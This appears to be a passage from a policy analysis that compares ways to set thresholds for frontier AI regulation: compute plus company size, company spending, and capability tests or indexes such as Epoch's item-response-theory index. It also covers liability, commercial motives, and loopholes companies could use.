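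*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. Liability requires no compute threshold, because a court looks at the harm a product has done, but it gives the public no safety report before the harm occurs. The two approaches can work together, and Anthropic proposed in June that following the federal rules should not protect a company from liability under state law.

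### Commercial interests

Anthropic would gain from a law that made its competitors do what it already does. It publishes system cards and risk reports voluntarily, so the new documents would take it relatively little extra work. One set of national rules would also be simpler to follow than several state laws, and limits on blocking would protect Anthropic's sales after its experience in June. Hashim thinks fear of the administration explains much of the draft. But Cimino said the bill would leave export controls in place, so the government could still try to use them as it did against Fable 5.

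The lower compute threshold is harder to explain by self-interest, because it would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the law, and the size test would exempt most of the small competitors that a company might want to burden.

Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in startups. Rules that raised startups' costs could reduce the value of such investments, and a higher threshold would exempt more startups. This interest doesn't make his forecast wrong. The forecast would be more persuasive, though, if it accounted for the size test.

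### Regulating companies instead of models

Anthropic's size test borrows from the broader idea that regulation of frontier AI should focus on the companies that develop it. Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argued for this in a 2025 article for the Carnegie Endowment. They proposed that the rules apply based on something like a company's total yearly spending on AI research or compute, and many of the rules would concern how the company works. They still saw some role for regulating individual models and their uses.

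The table compares this design with Anthropic's and with a threshold based on capability.

| | Compute and company size | Company spending | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures? | The developer, from training records and accounts | The developer's accountants, with an auditor or agency to check | The developer, an outside evaluator or a government body |
| When does the duty begin? | When the company meets both conditions | When yearly spending passes the limit, even before there is a model | When a model passes the test |
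| What happens with updates? | A new system card if the gain is material or the safeguards are weaker | Regular reports can cover them all | Someone has to test each update or decide that it needs no test |
| How could a company avoid it? | Distill a large model into a small one, or stay below the size limits | Move spending to another company or record it as something else | Choose easy tests, or fail to bring out what the model can do |

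A spending test suits the way companies now develop AI, because much of their compute goes into work other than a single training run. A law based on spending would also have applied to OpenAI's unreleased research model before the Hugging Face break-in, without anyone having to show that the model itself exceeded a compute threshold.

Accountants already know how to measure spending, but they would need to know which spending counts. A bank might spend $1 billion a year on AI that detects fraud without coming near the frontier. A developer could also rent its computers through a partner or put a research team in a separate company to report less spending. A rule that adds up the spending of affiliated companies, as SB 53 does with revenue, would catch the simplest versions of this.

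The design's main weakness is that it could miss a capable model that was cheap to develop. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek's V3 would cost about $2.3 million. DeepSeek also had to pay for staff and experiments, but an efficient developer could still come close to the leading models on a budget far below $1 billion. Regulators would need some way to cover such a company, much as the European Commission can designate a model below its threshold.

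Once a company is covered, the law must still specify which releases need a document. It could require one for every model, as the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have done, or rely on regular reports about the whole company. Regular reports avoid arguments about what counts as an update, but customers might use a new model for months before a report covers it.

California left unclear who counts as the developer when one company modifies another's model. Ball's draft statute defines anyone who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model's weights as the developer of the fine-tuned model. A spending threshold would keep companies like Airbnb from taking on a frontier laboratory's duties just because they had adapted a model for customer service.

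### Capability tests and capability indexes

A law could base its threshold on capability, regardless of compute or money. A cheap model from a small company would then need a safety report if tests showed it had dangerous abilities, while a large but harmless model would not.

Somebody has to run the test first, and a company that has done no testing can say it doesn't know that its model is dangerous. The law would therefore need a second rule about which models to test, which could be based on compute or company size. Tests also go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

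A law could also replace a pass mark on one test with a score on a capability index, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. A page of notes titled *Epoch AI* explains that this index uses item response theory, a method also used to score exams. In a common version of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. If a is 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and one four units above it should score 98%. Researchers estimate C and D together from the results of many models on many benchmarks. The estimate of a model's capability therefore takes into account how hard its benchmarks were, and two models can be compared even if they were not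 tested on exactly the same ones.

A law could also use an index to determine which updates need a report. Suppose it required one whenever a model scored at least five points above the company's last documented model. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, Claude 3.6 Sonnet 132.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 140.5. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a report, Claude 3.6 Sonnet would not need one, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet would.

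The law would have to name one version of the index and someone to maintain it. Anthropic's version includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. A company allowed to use its own version could add benchmarks on which its models did badly. An outside group could apply one standard to everyone, but it would need access to models before release for the report to be ready on time, and to models that stay inside the company.

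OpenAI's competing proposal for a federal law has similar gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had worked out how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how to define thresholds, measure risks or set up the bodies that would assess them.

In comments on the draft of the California report, LawAI recommended using compute as an initial filter and supplementing it with capability evaluations, exemptions and different levels of duty. Company size could be part of that filter. A large developer would test each model above 10^25 operations, and the results would determine how much it had to document. This would spare most startups and avoid treating every large model as equally dangerous, but it would still miss a small company with a dangerous model.

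In June, Anthropic said that dangerous models might take less compute to train in the future and that a capability threshold might then make sense. It wanted an agency to review the criteria every year. Hashim considers the leaked draft more rigid and argues that only Congress could strengthen its rules. If he is right, adding a capability threshold later would probably take another federal law.
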